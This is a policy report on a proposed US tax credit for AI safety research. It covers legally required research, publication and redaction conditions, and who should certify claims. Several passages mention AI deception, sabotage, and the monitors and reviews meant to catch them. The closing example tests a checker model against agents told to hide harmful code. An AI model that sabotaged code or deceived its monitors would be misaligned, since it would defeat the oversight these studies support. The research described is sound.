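Some environmental subsidies take account of legal duties. According to the Oregon Administrative Rules, Oregon began giving tax relief for pollution-control facilities in 1967, when controlling pollution only had to be "a substantial purpose" of the facility. Under the later wording, in Oregon Revised Statutes' *Definitions for ORS 468.155 to 468.190* (2019), a facility could qualify if its principal purpose was to meet an environmental agency's requirement. Otherwise, its sole purpose had to be controlling a substantial quantity of pollution or dealing properly with waste.

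Oregon therefore treated compulsory investment more leniently than voluntary investment. A factory that installed a filter on an agency's orders could pass even if it also wanted to sell the chemicals the filter recovered, while one that installed the same filter voluntarily, with the same hope, would fail. One possible justification is that an agency's order is independent evidence of why a company built something. A 2007 bill in the Oregon Legislature proposed dropping the distinction by replacing both tests with a requirement that the facility achieve an "environmental benefit".

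EU state aid rules limit the subsidies that member states can give companies. The 2023 version of their general exemption for environmental investment does not allow aid for merely complying with an EU standard already in force. A company can receive aid for going beyond the standard, or for meeting a newly adopted standard if it completes the investment at least 18 months before the standard takes effect.

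The two systems can subsidise different parts of the same expense. Suppose a factory could replace an old filter with an equivalent one for $400,000, but a new rule requires one that costs $700,000. If the old filter had already earned the Oregon credit, another provision of the Oregon Revised Statutes allowed the state to credit up to the $300,000 difference, which is the cost of complying with the rule. Under the EU's approach, the factory could receive aid only if the new filter exceeded the rule's requirements or was installed early enough.

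### Current and proposed duties

The EU's AI Act contains the duties most likely to prompt research. Since August 2025, it has required developers of new general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk" (broadly, the most capable ones) to evaluate them, test them against attack, assess and reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2026.

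The laws that California, New York and Illinois have enacted for the most advanced AI models mainly require companies to disclose what they do. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes these laws as centred on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. Illinois also requires large developers to undergo independent audits. California's law, SB 53, has applied since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027, so developers were still preparing for it in late 2026.

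*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three major bills before Congress, none of which is law. The MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer released an advanced model. The revised FRONTIER Act would rely on outside verification organisations and set no binding federal safety standards. The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside companies and require models to meet government standards. It would also let CAISI, the federal centre for AI standards, limit how fast capabilities grow and require "specified levels of meaningful human oversight".

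The table includes duties from two earlier documents. *Section-by-Section Summary* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) describes the July version of FRONTIER, and *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) describes SAFE AI.

| Duty | Enacted in | Proposed in | Does it involve research? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework | California, New York, Illinois | FRONTIER, SAFE AI | No, this is reporting |
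| Report serious incidents | EU and the three states | FRONTIER, SAFE AI | No, although finding the cause may |
| Evaluate models and test them against attack | EU | SAFE AI, with government evaluators | Only if existing tests are inadequate |
| Assess and reduce serious risks | EU | FRONTIER | Yes, if no known method works |
| Secure the model | EU | FRONTIER, through the framework | Only for new methods |
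| Submit to outside audit or verification | Illinois | FRONTIER, MONITOR | No |
| Obtain approval before release | – | MONITOR | Mostly reports and established tests |
| Meet standards for safety or human oversight | – | SAFE AI | Yes, if engineers have to find a method |

Most of these duties involve reporting, checking or established tests, so a credit limited to research would already exclude much of the cost of compliance. The difficult cases are duties that set a goal and let the developer choose the method.

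### Four ways to treat required research

The law could credit all required work that counts as research, as section 41 does. It could instead exclude any project a company needs to meet a legal duty, credit only the cost above the legal minimum, or credit compliance work only until the duty takes effect.

In the example, the $3 million spent on tests and reports fails the research test under every option. The table is based on the assumptions that the $1 million project passes the research test and that the developer could have complied with the law by adapting an existing detector for $600,000.

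| Option | Qualifying expenditure | Credit at 25%, ignoring the base year |
|---|---|---|
| Credit all research | $1 million | $250,000 |
| Exclude required work | None | None |
| Credit only the excess | $400,000 | $100,000 |
| Credit early compliance | $1 million if early, otherwise none | $250,000 or nothing |

### Why excluding required work could backfire

Excluding legally required work would save money, but it would give companies a reason to oppose new safety laws. Suppose a developer voluntarily spends $8 million a year on better ways for people to supervise AI agents, and receives a $2 million credit each year. If Congress passed the SAFE AI Act and CAISI made this work compulsory, the developer would lose the credit without changing anything it did, and the loss would be larger for companies that already did more of this work.

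The exclusion could also weaken developers' own safety frameworks. California requires large developers to comply with their frameworks, and the July version of FRONTIER would do the same nationally. A developer that promised in its framework to invent a better detector would make that research a legal duty and lose the credit for it, but it could keep the credit if it promised only to monitor its agents. Developers would therefore have a tax reason to make vaguer promises.

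If the credit excluded work the law already requires, the same research could qualify at one company but not at another. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, FRONTIER's framework duty would apply to developers with more than $50 million of revenue and at least $1 billion of AI development spending over three years. A smaller company could claim the credit for a detector that a larger one had to develop without it. If the exclusion also covered work required by foreign laws, a US developer could lose the credit for work in California because it sold its model in Germany.

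Voluntary commitments raise a similar problem, because a company could lose money by signing one if the tax law treated it as a requirement. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that six companies have agreed with the White House to form internal safety-monitoring teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum internal standards for technical safety controls in place by 31 January 2027. The tax law should count as requirements only those duties that a government or court can enforce.

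### The legal minimum is hard to price

Crediting only spending beyond the legal minimum would avoid paying companies to comply with the law, and it works reasonably well when the law sets a number. If a rule limits a factory's emissions to 100 units and the factory cuts them to 60, engineers can estimate the cost of the additional 40-unit cut.

AI laws rarely set such numbers. The American Enterprise Institute regards mandatory transparency as the right starting point because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can. The policy newsletter Policy Gradients similarly praises FRONTIER for leaving detailed technical standards out of the law. Leaving them out may make the rules last longer, but it leaves the tax inspector without a clear legal minimum to subtract from a company's claim.

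In the example, the developer's adviser might argue that a $200,000 detector would have satisfied the law, while an inspector might put the cost of compliance at $900,000. The credit would be $200,000 on the adviser's estimate and $25,000 on the inspector's. Vague duties make the lower estimate easier to defend, so companies would have another reason to lobby for them.

### Early compliance

A temporary credit for early compliance could bring safety work forward without paying for it forever. But the EU's rule, which requires the work to be finished 18 months before a requirement takes effect, would not suit AI legislation. Most of SAFE AI would take effect 18 months after enactment, according to Hashim and colleagues, so a developer would have to finish the work by the day the bill became law. A three-month rule would give the developer 15 months after enactment.

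Even a shorter rule would help only if companies knew what they had to do. The July version of FRONTIER gave the regulator 180 days to write three sets of rules, including the minimum requirements for safety frameworks. Until then, a developer could only guess at those requirements. The option also gives companies a reason to lobby for later deadlines, which would give them longer to claim.

### The case for paying anyway

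The main argument for crediting required research is that other companies may be able to use the result. When a law imposes the same duty on ten developers, each has a reason to wait for another to invent a method and then copy it. If one developer spends $1 million on a detector and the other nine learn from it, a $250,000 credit would cover a quarter of the cost. The credit would not guarantee that anyone shared the method, and the argument does not apply when ten companies separately run the same established test.

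A legal duty also does not guarantee compliance. IAPP's *A bipartisan blockbuster bill on AI* puts the state laws' liability caps at $1 million to $3 million. Reputational damage aside, a developer facing $5 million in compliance costs and a penalty of at most $3 million could save money by breaking the law. A 25% credit would not change that, because it would reduce the cost only to $3.75 million. A higher penalty would be more effective. Under FRONTIER's July version, which sets penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day, a week-long violation could cost $7 million.

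Crediting all required research could still be expensive. If a new law made ten developers each spend $20 million a year on research, a 25% credit would cost $50 million a year, and much of that work would have happened without the credit. But excluding required work would discourage both new laws and specific safety commitments, and calculating how much spending exceeds the legal requirement would depend on figures that nobody can check.

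### The $4 million line

The safety credit should cover required research on the same terms as voluntary research. Once a method becomes standard practice, using it would no longer pass the research test, so the credit would stop covering that work even if the law still required it. If a future law set a measurable safety standard, Congress could switch to crediting only spending beyond what that standard requires.

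The statute should also state that complying with a safety law counts as a safety purpose. Otherwise an inspector could reject the $1 million detector under a dominant-purpose rule because the developer mainly wanted to avoid a fine. Oregon's principal-purpose test prevented this by treating compliance itself as an acceptable purpose.

The detector in this line is a separate project. If the developer had built it as part of the $30 million training project, the incremental rule would probably exclude it, because even a purely commercial version of the model would have to comply with the law. This would give developers some reason to run legally required research separately. A project should count as separate only if it has its own staff, budget and research question, so that developers cannot move a product's ordinary compliance costs into it.

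On these terms, the developer's $4 million budget line includes $1 million of qualifying expenditure, which earns a $250,000 credit. The reports earn no credit. Suppose $2 million of the remaining $3 million pays for established pre-release tests. If Congress created the separate 10% credit for such tests and let legally required ones qualify, the developer would receive another $200,000. Congress should exclude required tests from that credit because the developer must run them anyway. The exclusion would give developers some reason to oppose mandatory testing, but in this case they would lose only a $200,000 credit on $2 million of tests.

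## Requiring publication of results

A credit for the $1 million detector is a better use of public money if other developers can learn how the detector works. Ordinary research credits do not require companies to share this knowledge. A company can claim the Section 41 credit for research it keeps secret, and although transferability of results is one of the OECD criteria, internal records are enough to meet it. A safety credit meant to spread knowledge therefore needs a publication condition.

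### The condition in the memo

Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed making publication a condition of the credit, with redactions allowed for security, so that other AI developers would benefit. Haykel adds that outsiders could then judge whether the credit was paying for meaningful safety research. The Treasury and the IRS would set the standards for an acceptable publication.

The agencies would have a lot to decide, because neither the memo nor the explainer sets a publication deadline, names anyone to approve redactions, mentions failed projects or provides for recovering the credit from a company that publishes nothing.

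Outsiders could not judge the credit from papers alone, because federal law generally bars the IRS from disclosing what is on a company's tax return. A reader of a paper on deception would not know whether the developer had claimed $100,000 for the work, $10 million or nothing. The statute should give each project a public number, require the developer to print it on the paper, and have the Treasury publish the amount claimed under that number.

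### What developers publish now

The leading companies already publish some safety research voluntarily. Delaney and colleagues found 80 safety papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published over 31 months, an average of just under one per company per month. Outsiders don't know how many projects ended without a paper, so they cannot tell what share of the companies' safety research these papers represent.

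The number of papers is also a poor measure of their usefulness. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) reports that researchers at AI companies read their rivals' papers and risk reports to learn how to train and monitor models, but usually don't find the practical detail they need. Companies still share this information mainly through public documents, because it is socially and legally difficult to give a competitor detailed information in private. Cotra, who worked on METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack, adds that attempts at private exchange between laboratories have been very difficult.

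Anthropic says it does not publish everything relevant to its safety work because some of it could help malicious actors and some, such as information about computing and training, is commercially sensitive. A publication condition has to treat these reasons differently, since only the first gives the public a reason to want secrecy.

### Clinical trials and grant conditions

Clinical trials show how well a legal duty to disclose results works in practice. *Registration and reporting of clinical trials affiliated with California universities* describes the US rules, which come from a 2007 law and 2016 regulations. The organisation responsible for a covered trial must register it within 21 days of enrolling the first patient and report summary results within 12 months of the primary completion date, roughly when researchers collect the last data on the main outcome. The National Institutes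 of Health (NIH) adopted a similar policy in 2016 for trials it funds.

Many companies and researchers miss the deadline. In March 2026 the FDA sent messages to more than 2,200 of them about missing results from over 3,000 trials. According to RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists, the agency found no results for 29.6% of the studies that were very likely to be subject to the reporting requirement. Some of those studies may have been within the law, because the messages appear to have reached trials with valid permission to delay, according to Citeline, which sells information on drug development.

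Late reporting is even more common. *Analysis of Postapproval Clinical Trials of Therapeutics* examined 300 finished trials of treatments already on the market. By July 2018, 204 had reported results, but 177 of those took 12 months or longer. Only 27 of the 300, or 9%, had reported within a year.

The FDA can count missing results because trials register at the start. A safety credit should also require projects to register at the start, because without a list of them nobody would notice that a paper was missing. *The importance of ClinicalTrials.gov in informing trial design, conduct, and results* lists the earliest drug trials among the many studies the law does not cover. The credit should not include a similar exemption for early exploratory work, because that is the work most important to share.

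An agency has more leverage if it can withhold money than if it can only send reminders. NIH requires its grantees to put their papers in a free public archive, and can delay the next year's funding if they do not. But an open-access rule like this does not require researchers to write up their results.

### What publication could give away

Some of the example developer's projects would be risky to publish in full:

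| Project | Annual cost | What a full account could reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Preventing the theft of model weights | $2 million | Which simulated thefts succeeded |
| Devising new tests of models | $3 million | The questions, which could end up in other models' training data and spoil the test |
| Studying how models represent information | $8 million | How to make a model more capable, for example by removing parts that are only noise |

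The developer could publish most of the theft research and withhold the attacks that still work. For the new tests, it could explain how it wrote the questions and release a small sample.

The $8 million study is a harder case because its main finding may be useful for improving capabilities. When Anthropic redacted METR's assessment of its research speed, it said the information could accelerate other developers. That is a safety reason if faster progress is dangerous, but a company would also say it to protect its lead. The memo's phrase "appropriate security considerations" could cover both motives, and an official would have little chance of working out which was stronger.

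An easier test would be how long the harm from publication lasts. A commercial advantage usually fades as competitors catch up, so it justifies a delay at most. Instructions for attacking systems already in use can remain dangerous for years, so they may justify permanent redaction.

### What redaction can hide

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, has a redacted public version and a fuller internal one. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes assessed part of the internal version for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). Examples missing from the public version led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic had the right to veto their review or redact any of it, but removed nothing. Without the review, the public would not have known that the missing examples affected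 how strong the monitoring appeared.

Another part of the same report estimated how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, which the public version put at less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less certain, with a central estimate just below two and a higher figure considered plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's main indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. The public figure was consistent with the private estimate, but readers could not see how close that estimate was to two.

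A research paper could mislead in the same way. A developer might report that its new detector catches 95% of deceptive answers, but withhold the answers it missed because they would help attackers. If every missed answer involved sabotaged code, the detector would be far less useful than readers would infer from the 95% figure. A redaction rule should therefore require developers to describe the type of failure even when they withhold the examples.

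An independent specialist could also read the full version and state publicly whether the redactions matter. In March 2026, for example, METR reviewed a report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, saw material omitted from the public version, and judged the redactions against four criteria (METR, 2026). For its Frontier Risk Report, METR stated that no redacted information was important to its conclusions except where it noted this in the report.

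Such a statement is useful, but readers must still trust the specialist. Brinsa quotes METR as saying that Anthropic's later redactions left readers relying on METR's judgement "much more than would be ideal". Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, also acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

### Failed projects and thin papers

Companies have little reason to write up research that did not work. Applied Clinical Trials' *FDA Reminds More Than 2,200 Sponsors and Researchers* (2026) reports the FDA's complaint that companies too often suppress unfavourable results, which makes treatments look better than they are. In AI safety, unpublished failures also waste money. If a developer tries five detectors at $200,000 each and publishes only the one that works, a competitor could spend $800,000 repeating the four failures.

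A short entry in a public register would be enough to meet the publication requirement. The credit should not depend on acceptance by a journal or conference, because reviewers may reject a negative result as uninteresting. Before starting a project, the developer would record its research question and how it planned to measure the answer. At the end, it would report on each of those measures, whatever the outcome. A developer that registered ten projects and reported on four would keep the credit only for those four.

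A developer might still give up the credit to hide an embarrassing failure. On a $400,000 project, that would cost it only $100,000. Other researchers could at least see from the register that the project had started and produced no report, and could ask why.

A company could also satisfy the rule with two vague pages. Cotra's standard for useful evidence is that another company can reproduce the method on its own systems. Patent law similarly requires an applicant to describe an invention well enough for a skilled person to make and use it. The Treasury could ask outside specialists to read a random sample, perhaps 20 of every 400 reports, and list anything missing that they would need to repeat the work. Repeating it would usually be too expensive, and often impossible without access to the developer's models.

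### Comparing four designs

The figures below are for one year of the $8 million study. The first three designs use a 25% credit. The fourth pays 25% for published work and 15% for unpublished work.

| Design | How an agency would check it | Credit lost if the developer does not comply |
|---|---|---|
| Full publication within a year of the project's end | Match reports to the register and read a sample | $2 million |
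| Publication delayed by up to two years | The same, with a later deadline | $2 million |
| Confidential deposit with an agency, plus a public summary | An independent specialist compares the two | $2 million |
| Higher rate for published work | Match reports to the register before paying the extra amount | $800,000 |

Requiring full publication would spread the most knowledge, but it would keep some valuable work from receiving the credit. A developer researching weight theft, for example, might have to give up a $500,000 credit to keep its security weaknesses secret, and the public would probably prefer that they stay secret.

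Long publication delays make the results less useful. After two years, competitors may have discovered the method themselves or moved to models on which it no longer works. A long delay also makes the credit harder to recover if the company doesn't publish. Suppose the $8 million study runs from 2027 to 2029, and the developer files its 2027 return in October 2028. The IRS normally has until October 2031 to reopen that return. With a one-year deadline, the results are due in December 2030, which leaves the IRS time to reopen it. With a two-year deadline, they are due in December 2031, when the IRS can no longer recover the first year's $2 million. Congress could avoid this by adding the repayment to the company's tax for the year in which it misses the deadline, much as it does when a company sells property too soon after claiming an investment credit.

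Confidential deposit protects dangerous details and preserves a full record that officials can examine later. But competitors would learn only what was in the summary, and the agency's records of unfixed weaknesses from every major laboratory would be an obvious target for spies. Very sensitive material could stay on the developer's premises, where the specialist could read it.

The two-rate design lets a developer keep a finding secret by giving up part of the credit. Suppose writing up the study costs $100,000 and secrecy is worth $1 million to the developer. If the whole $2 million credit depends on publication, the developer publishes. If publication only adds $800,000 to a base credit of $1.2 million, the developer keeps the finding secret and collects the base credit. If secrecy were worth $3 million, the developer would not publish under either design, but it would still receive $1.2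 million under the two-rate design. That payment is hard to justify, since a developer needs little subsidy to produce a finding so valuable to it.

The best arrangement would require every claimant to register its projects and deposit full results. The claimant would receive 15% when it filed its return and the other 10% only after publication, so the IRS would not have to recover the 10% from a company that published nothing. A developer that failed to deposit its results would also have to repay the 15%.

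Redactions that keep attack methods secret should not reduce the rate if the developer describes what is missing and an independent specialist confirms that the published version is not misleading. Redactions for commercial reasons would keep the rate at 15% until the developer removed them. The $8 million study would earn $1.2 million at first and another $800,000 on publication. The weight-theft research, if it qualified, could earn its full $500,000 without revealing to thieves which attacks still worked.

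## Choosing who certifies doubtful claims

Someone has to decide whether a project was research and whether it was safety work. A government can let the company make both judgements on its tax return and audit some returns later, as the United States does for the section 41 credit. Or it can have a technical body approve the work before the tax authority looks at the costs, as Germany does.

### Self-assessment in the United States

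A US company claims the section 41 credit on Form 6765. For tax years beginning after 2025, the IRS's *Instructions for Form 6765* (2025) require most claimants to break the claim down by business component. The company lists its components from most to least expensive until they cover 80% of its qualifying spending or it has listed 50, then combines the rest on one line. For each component it gives a name or code, the type of component, the kind of software if any, and the amounts for wages, supplies, rented computers and contractors. Some small businesses are exempt.

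The form also has a column for describing what the research was meant to discover, but companies must complete it only when they claim or increase the credit on an amended return. On an original return, an examiner might see "Project 17, software, $9 million" and be unable to tell whether the engineers were studying deception or making a chatbot faster. A developer with $40 million of qualifying spending could also leave up to $8 million of it, worth $2 million at a 25% rate, in the combined line. A safety credit should require a separate entry and a short description for every project.

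If the IRS audits the claim, the company has the burden of proof. The IRS tells examiners to start by requesting a list of projects with a full description of each, and to consider interviewing staff to check the records. A dispute can last much longer than the three years the agency normally has to reopen a return. In *George*, the Tax Court ruled in 2026 on poultry trials that had ended in 2014. By the end of a dispute that long over an AI project, the models would be out of use and the team that built them would probably have split up.

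Self-assessment lets a company claim the credit without waiting for permission, and the government spends nothing on reviewing claims that it never examines. But a cautious company may leave out work that qualifies, while an aggressive one can claim doubtful work and hope that the claim isn't examined.

### How Germany certifies research

Germany introduced a research tax credit in 2020, with a separate certification office to decide what counts as research. The procedure comes from the Bundesministerium für Bildung und Forschung's *Forschungszulagen-Bescheinigungsverordnung* (2020), a regulation that the government last amended in 2024:

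1. The company applies online before, during or after the project. It describes the work and gives the expected time, staff and cost. It also names any adviser it paid to help with the application.
2. The office's staff decide whether the project is research. They can ask for more documents or visit the site. In exceptional cases they can consult outside experts, who must keep the application secret and have no conflict of interest.
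3. The office is supposed to decide within three months of receiving a complete application. It gives reasons for each project and sends the certificate to the tax office.
4. If the office refuses, the company can file an objection.
5. After the end of the business year, the company claims the credit from the tax office, which checks the costs.

The certificate binds the tax office on whether the project is research, but not on how much the company spent or when the project began and ended. Under the German finance ministry's guidance, BMF (2023), a certificate lasts for the whole project unless the work changes. A new aim or an added work package requires a new certificate, and the tax office can ask for one if a project runs far over its planned budget or schedule. The ministry has since issued a letter that tightens the rules on evidence, according to innoscripta's *Forschungszulage* (2026).

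The readers are scientists but not specialists in each topic. For example, *Die Forschungszulage in der Praxis* (Mamat, 2026), a funding consultant's guide for the chemical industry, describes the typical reader as a chemist but not an absolute specialist. General training may be enough to recognise a research project in chemistry, but deciding whether a training method reduces deception or just improves a product requires closer knowledge of the field.

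By the end of June 2025, about 19,000 companies had submitted 45,000 projects, according to *Forschungszulage* (2025), a policy brief from the economic research institute ZEW. The office had approved about 24,500 in full and 8,500 in part, or 73% in total. The final share will be higher if some of the others were still waiting for a decision. The office rejects a fifth to a quarter of proposed spending for not meeting the OECD's research criteria.

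Under self-assessment, much of that spending might have earned a credit without anyone questioning it. The comparison isn't exact, since companies may apply more freely when an office will correct them at no charge. Even so, a refusal rate that high suggests many honest applicants misjudge what counts as research, and the line between safety and capabilities work is harder to judge.

Companies often face more paperwork after the office's approval. In a survey of machinery makers, ZEW (2024) found that tax offices accepted the costs in nearly all cases, usually in full, but about half the companies had to answer further questions or send more documents. According to a legislator's question in the Senatsverwaltung für Finanzen's *Umsetzung der steuerlichen Forschungszulage durch die Berliner Finanzverwaltung* (2025), companies complained that Berlin's tax offices were slow to process claims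 for 2024 onwards. ZEW adds that having to describe every project deters companies with many small ones.

Less money is also at stake in Germany. The law caps a company's claimable spending at €12 million a year, so a large company receives at most €3 million from the main 25% rate. For the example developer, $7.5 million could depend on the classification of one training project, so it would contest a refusal harder.

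### The Netherlands, Australia and Spain

Other countries divide the work differently:

| Country | What the company files | Who decides | Effect of the decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | A plan and an estimate of research hours, before the work starts | Technical advisers at the government's enterprise agency, normally within three months | Sets the amount the company can deduct from payroll tax, for up to a year |
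| Australia | An optional request for an "advance finding" on current or planned work | The industry department, on behalf of a statutory board | Binds the tax office for up to three income years |
| Spain | A project report from an accredited private certifier, usually after the year's work | The science ministry, which relies on the certifier's report | Binds the tax authority on whether the work is research or innovation |

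The Dutch agency comes closest to approving the whole claim. The company later reports the hours it actually worked, and the agency can visit, correct the figure and impose fines. The company can object to a decision with the agency and then appeal to a specialised business tribunal. This system suits a subsidy based mainly on staff time, but an annual application would be awkward for a three-year safety study.

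In Australia, most companies assess their own work and register it with the department each year. They ask for an advance finding only when they want certainty, and they can take an unfavourable one to an internal review and then to a tribunal. Making the procedure optional keeps the number of applications down, but the companies with the weakest claims have the least reason to apply.

Spain relies on private certifiers. The company chooses and pays the certifier, whose accreditation depends on competence and impartiality. The state therefore doesn't need a large technical staff, but a certifier that is too strict may lose customers. Factory audits in Gujarat had the same weakness before the experiment there.

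### Historic buildings

The United States already splits some tax decisions between two agencies. The orphan drug credit covers only clinical testing done after the FDA designates the drug as a treatment for a rare disease, and the IRS then deals with the costs.

The credit for restoring historic buildings is a more useful model because an agency reviews the work both before it starts and after it is finished. An owner who wants the 20% credit applies to the National Park Service through the state's historic preservation office. The application has three parts: evidence that the building is historic, a description of the planned work, and a request to certify the finished work. If the owner promised to repair the original windows but replaced them with plastic ones, the Park Service can refuse the final certificate. The owner can appeal within the Park Service. The IRS decides which costs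 count toward the credit.

A safety credit could use the same two checks. The developer would learn whether its planned work qualified before it spent the money, because the plan would need approval first. Checking the finished work would then identify a project that began as a study of deception and ended as a product feature.

### Who could certify safety research

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal office that tests AI models, is the obvious candidate to certify doubtful claims for a US credit. The UK's AI Security Institute has experience choosing research, and private evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research know how developers work.

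| | CAISI | UK AI Security Institute | Private evaluators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expertise | Strong on testing | Strong on testing and on selecting alignment research | Strong, with recent experience inside developers |
| Capacity | Small budget and a limit on expert hiring | Already committed to British work | Small teams |
| Conflict of interest | Needs developers' cooperation to test models | Developers help to pay for its research grants | Depend on developers for access and sometimes money |
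| Secrecy | Federal staff face penalties for leaking trade secrets | US companies would have to give secrets to a foreign government | Depends on contracts, and staff may later join a competitor |
| Political independence | Weak, as part of the Commerce Department | Independent of Washington but part of the British government | Strong |

No candidate does well on every criterion. The British institute would be a natural choice for a British credit, but Congress is unlikely to let a foreign government decide who qualifies for a US one. The institute could still advise on methods or lend experts for cases that involve no confidential material.

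CAISI's main problems are its size and legal position. It is part of NIST and was called the AI Safety Institute under President Biden. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that Congress gave it up to $10 million for fiscal 2026. In June 2026 a House committee voted unanimously for a bill that would establish the centre in law, rename it the Center for AI Security and Innovation, and authorise $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032. The sponsor, Jay Obernolte, called that sum insufficient, but withdrew amendments that would have raised it to $100 million and removed the cap on how many "critical technical experts" the centre could hire.

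Certification would take up a large part of such a budget. If companies submitted 600 doubtful projects a year and each took 40 hours to review, the work would take 24,000 hours, or about 14 full-time specialists. At $300,000 each, including overheads, they would cost $4.2 million, which is 42% of the 2026 budget and 21% of the authorised $20 million. Congress also still has to appropriate the authorised funds each year. The safety credit should therefore come with its own funding for certification and an exemption from the hiring cap.

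Political pressure is harder to deal with. An administration that disliked a company could delay its certificates, and one that wanted faster AI development could approve capabilities research. Developers could also apply pressure, because CAISI might hesitate to refuse a credit to a company whose models it wanted to test. Congress could reduce both risks by creating a separate certification office within the centre, whose director serves a fixed term and can be dismissed only for cause. The staff who test a company's models would have no part in its tax rulings.

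However, the Supreme Court has limited Congress's power to protect agency heads from dismissal, so a president might still be able to remove the director. Requiring written reasons, assigning cases at random and allowing appeals would give some protection even then.

Documents sent directly to a certifying body might not be as confidential as a tax return. Congress should extend the same protection by statute to every application and require any outside expert who reads one to keep it confidential.

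Arbel suggests that an attestation body could also publish a leaderboard of which companies solve recognised safety problems first. A different organisation should run the leaderboard, because a body that had ranked a company first for its work on deception might find it awkward to rule later that the same work was ordinary product development.

Private evaluators would be most useful as members of expert panels. The office would choose and pay the panel members, so the developer could not hire a sympathetic evaluator. Members should have no current financial tie to the applicant or its direct competitors, and should disclose jobs and job offers from the previous four years.

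### A model procedure

The best design would combine US self-assessment for clear cases with German certification for doubtful ones. Every project would start with an entry in the register that the publication condition already requires, and would then take one of three routes:

| Route | When it applies | Who decides | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic approval | The project matches a listed method and is not mixed | The company, after the office checks that the form is complete | 14 days |
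| Advance ruling | The project is mixed, uses an unlisted method or is otherwise doubtful | One specialist at the office | 90 days |
| Expert panel | The specialist cannot decide, or the company objects to the ruling | Three experts from a standing pool | Another 60 days |

The automatic route resembles an idea from ZEW, which recommends faster treatment for companies that have already had projects approved. Basing the automatic route on the activity would be safer than basing it on the company, because a laboratory with an excellent record in interpretability could still submit a commercial training project next.

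A ruling would bind the IRS for up to three years on whether the project was research and whether it was safety work, as long as the facts were true and the company followed its plan. The IRS would still decide the amount, including the cost of the commercial version of a mixed product. For a method not on the list, the office would approve the choice of tests in advance, and the ruling would depend on the result of the effect test.

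The German regulation lets a company block outside experts by objecting when applying. A safety credit should not copy that, because the hardest projects most need specialists. The company could instead object to a particular panel member who had a conflict of interest or might join a competitor, and the office would choose someone else.

#### Deadlines

Germany allows applications after a project has finished. That is convenient for small companies, but it lets them describe their motives with hindsight. Developers should have to apply within three months of starting a doubtful project.

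The law must also say what happens if the office misses its deadline. Approving the project automatically would encourage companies to submit hundreds of applications at once, and refusing it automatically would punish them for the office's delay. A better rule would let the company claim the credit provisionally. If the office later refused the project, the company would repay the credit with interest but without a penalty.

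An application should also preserve the company's right to claim, because otherwise a slow decision could cause the company to lose the entire credit. A German draft law described in WTS's *Tax Weekly* (2026) would preserve that right for applications that reach the certification office before the ordinary tax deadline.

#### Appeals

A company could appeal a specialist's refusal to the panel within 30 days. If the panel also refused, the company could go to the Tax Court, which would review the panel's reasons and the documents the panel had read. The court could correct legal mistakes, such as a misreading of the list. Disputes about costs would follow the IRS's ordinary process.

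#### Audits and penalties

Automatic approval depends on a real chance of being caught. Suppose a company falsely claims a credit of amount *C*, and the chance that an auditor rejects it is *q*. If caught, it repays *C* plus a penalty of *p* times *C*. Ignoring paperwork and interest, its average gain is:

(1 − *q*) × *C* − *q* × *p* × *C*

The gain falls to zero when *p* = (1 − *q*) ÷ *q*. If auditors catch 10% of false claims, the penalty would have to be nine times the credit to make cheating unprofitable. If they catch half, a penalty equal to the credit is enough.

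Legislatures are unlikely to impose a ninefold penalty on a company that misread a vague entry on the list. The office should therefore audit every automatically approved project that costs more than $5 million, and a random 10% of smaller ones. The random audits would also show which entries companies most often misread.

US tax law generally sets penalties of 20% for careless errors and 75% for civil fraud, and the safety credit could use both. A company that described its project fully and followed the office's ruling should pay no penalty, even if the ruling was wrong. German law goes further in punishing false claims. BMF explains that obtaining Germany's research credit through deliberately false statements is a crime, as tax evasion is, and that recklessly false statements can lead to a fine.

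The office should also copy Germany's rule on naming paid advisers. The rule's stated purposes are to protect applicants and detect abuse earlier (Bundesrat, 2024). If one consultant's clients described 40 unrelated projects as "detecting deceptive behaviour" in identical words, reviewers could trace the wording to the consultant and check those claims more closely.

### A second model that checks an agent

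Suppose a developer sells an AI agent that writes computer code. The developer wants a second model to read each change the agent proposes and block any that look like sabotage. The tool would also catch ordinary programming mistakes, a feature customers would pay for. Managers had already approved $1.5 million for a tool that finds mistakes. Adding the research on sabotage raises the budget to $2.4 million.

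If the developer assessed itself, it could label the whole project "oversight of AI agents" and claim $600,000 at a 25% rate. Under the model procedure, the project is mixed, so the developer has to apply for a ruling:

1. On 3 January it registers the project and files its research plan, the original $1.5 million budget and its product plans. The main research question is whether a model overlooks sabotage by a copy of itself more often than sabotage by a different model.
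2. On 24 January a specialist accepts that the work is research. Nobody knows which pairing of models will catch the most sabotage without blocking too many harmless changes, and the team will compare three. The specialist asks how the team will distinguish sabotage from mistakes.
3. On 14 February the developer replies that it will instruct some agents to hide harmful code and leave others to work normally. The specialist is unsure whether following such an instruction is a fair test of sabotage, and refers the question to a panel.
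4. On 20 March the panel approves the experiments on sabotage, on condition that the team also tests agents that have learned to sabotage code without an explicit instruction. It refuses the work on ordinary mistakes, which customers already pay to avoid.

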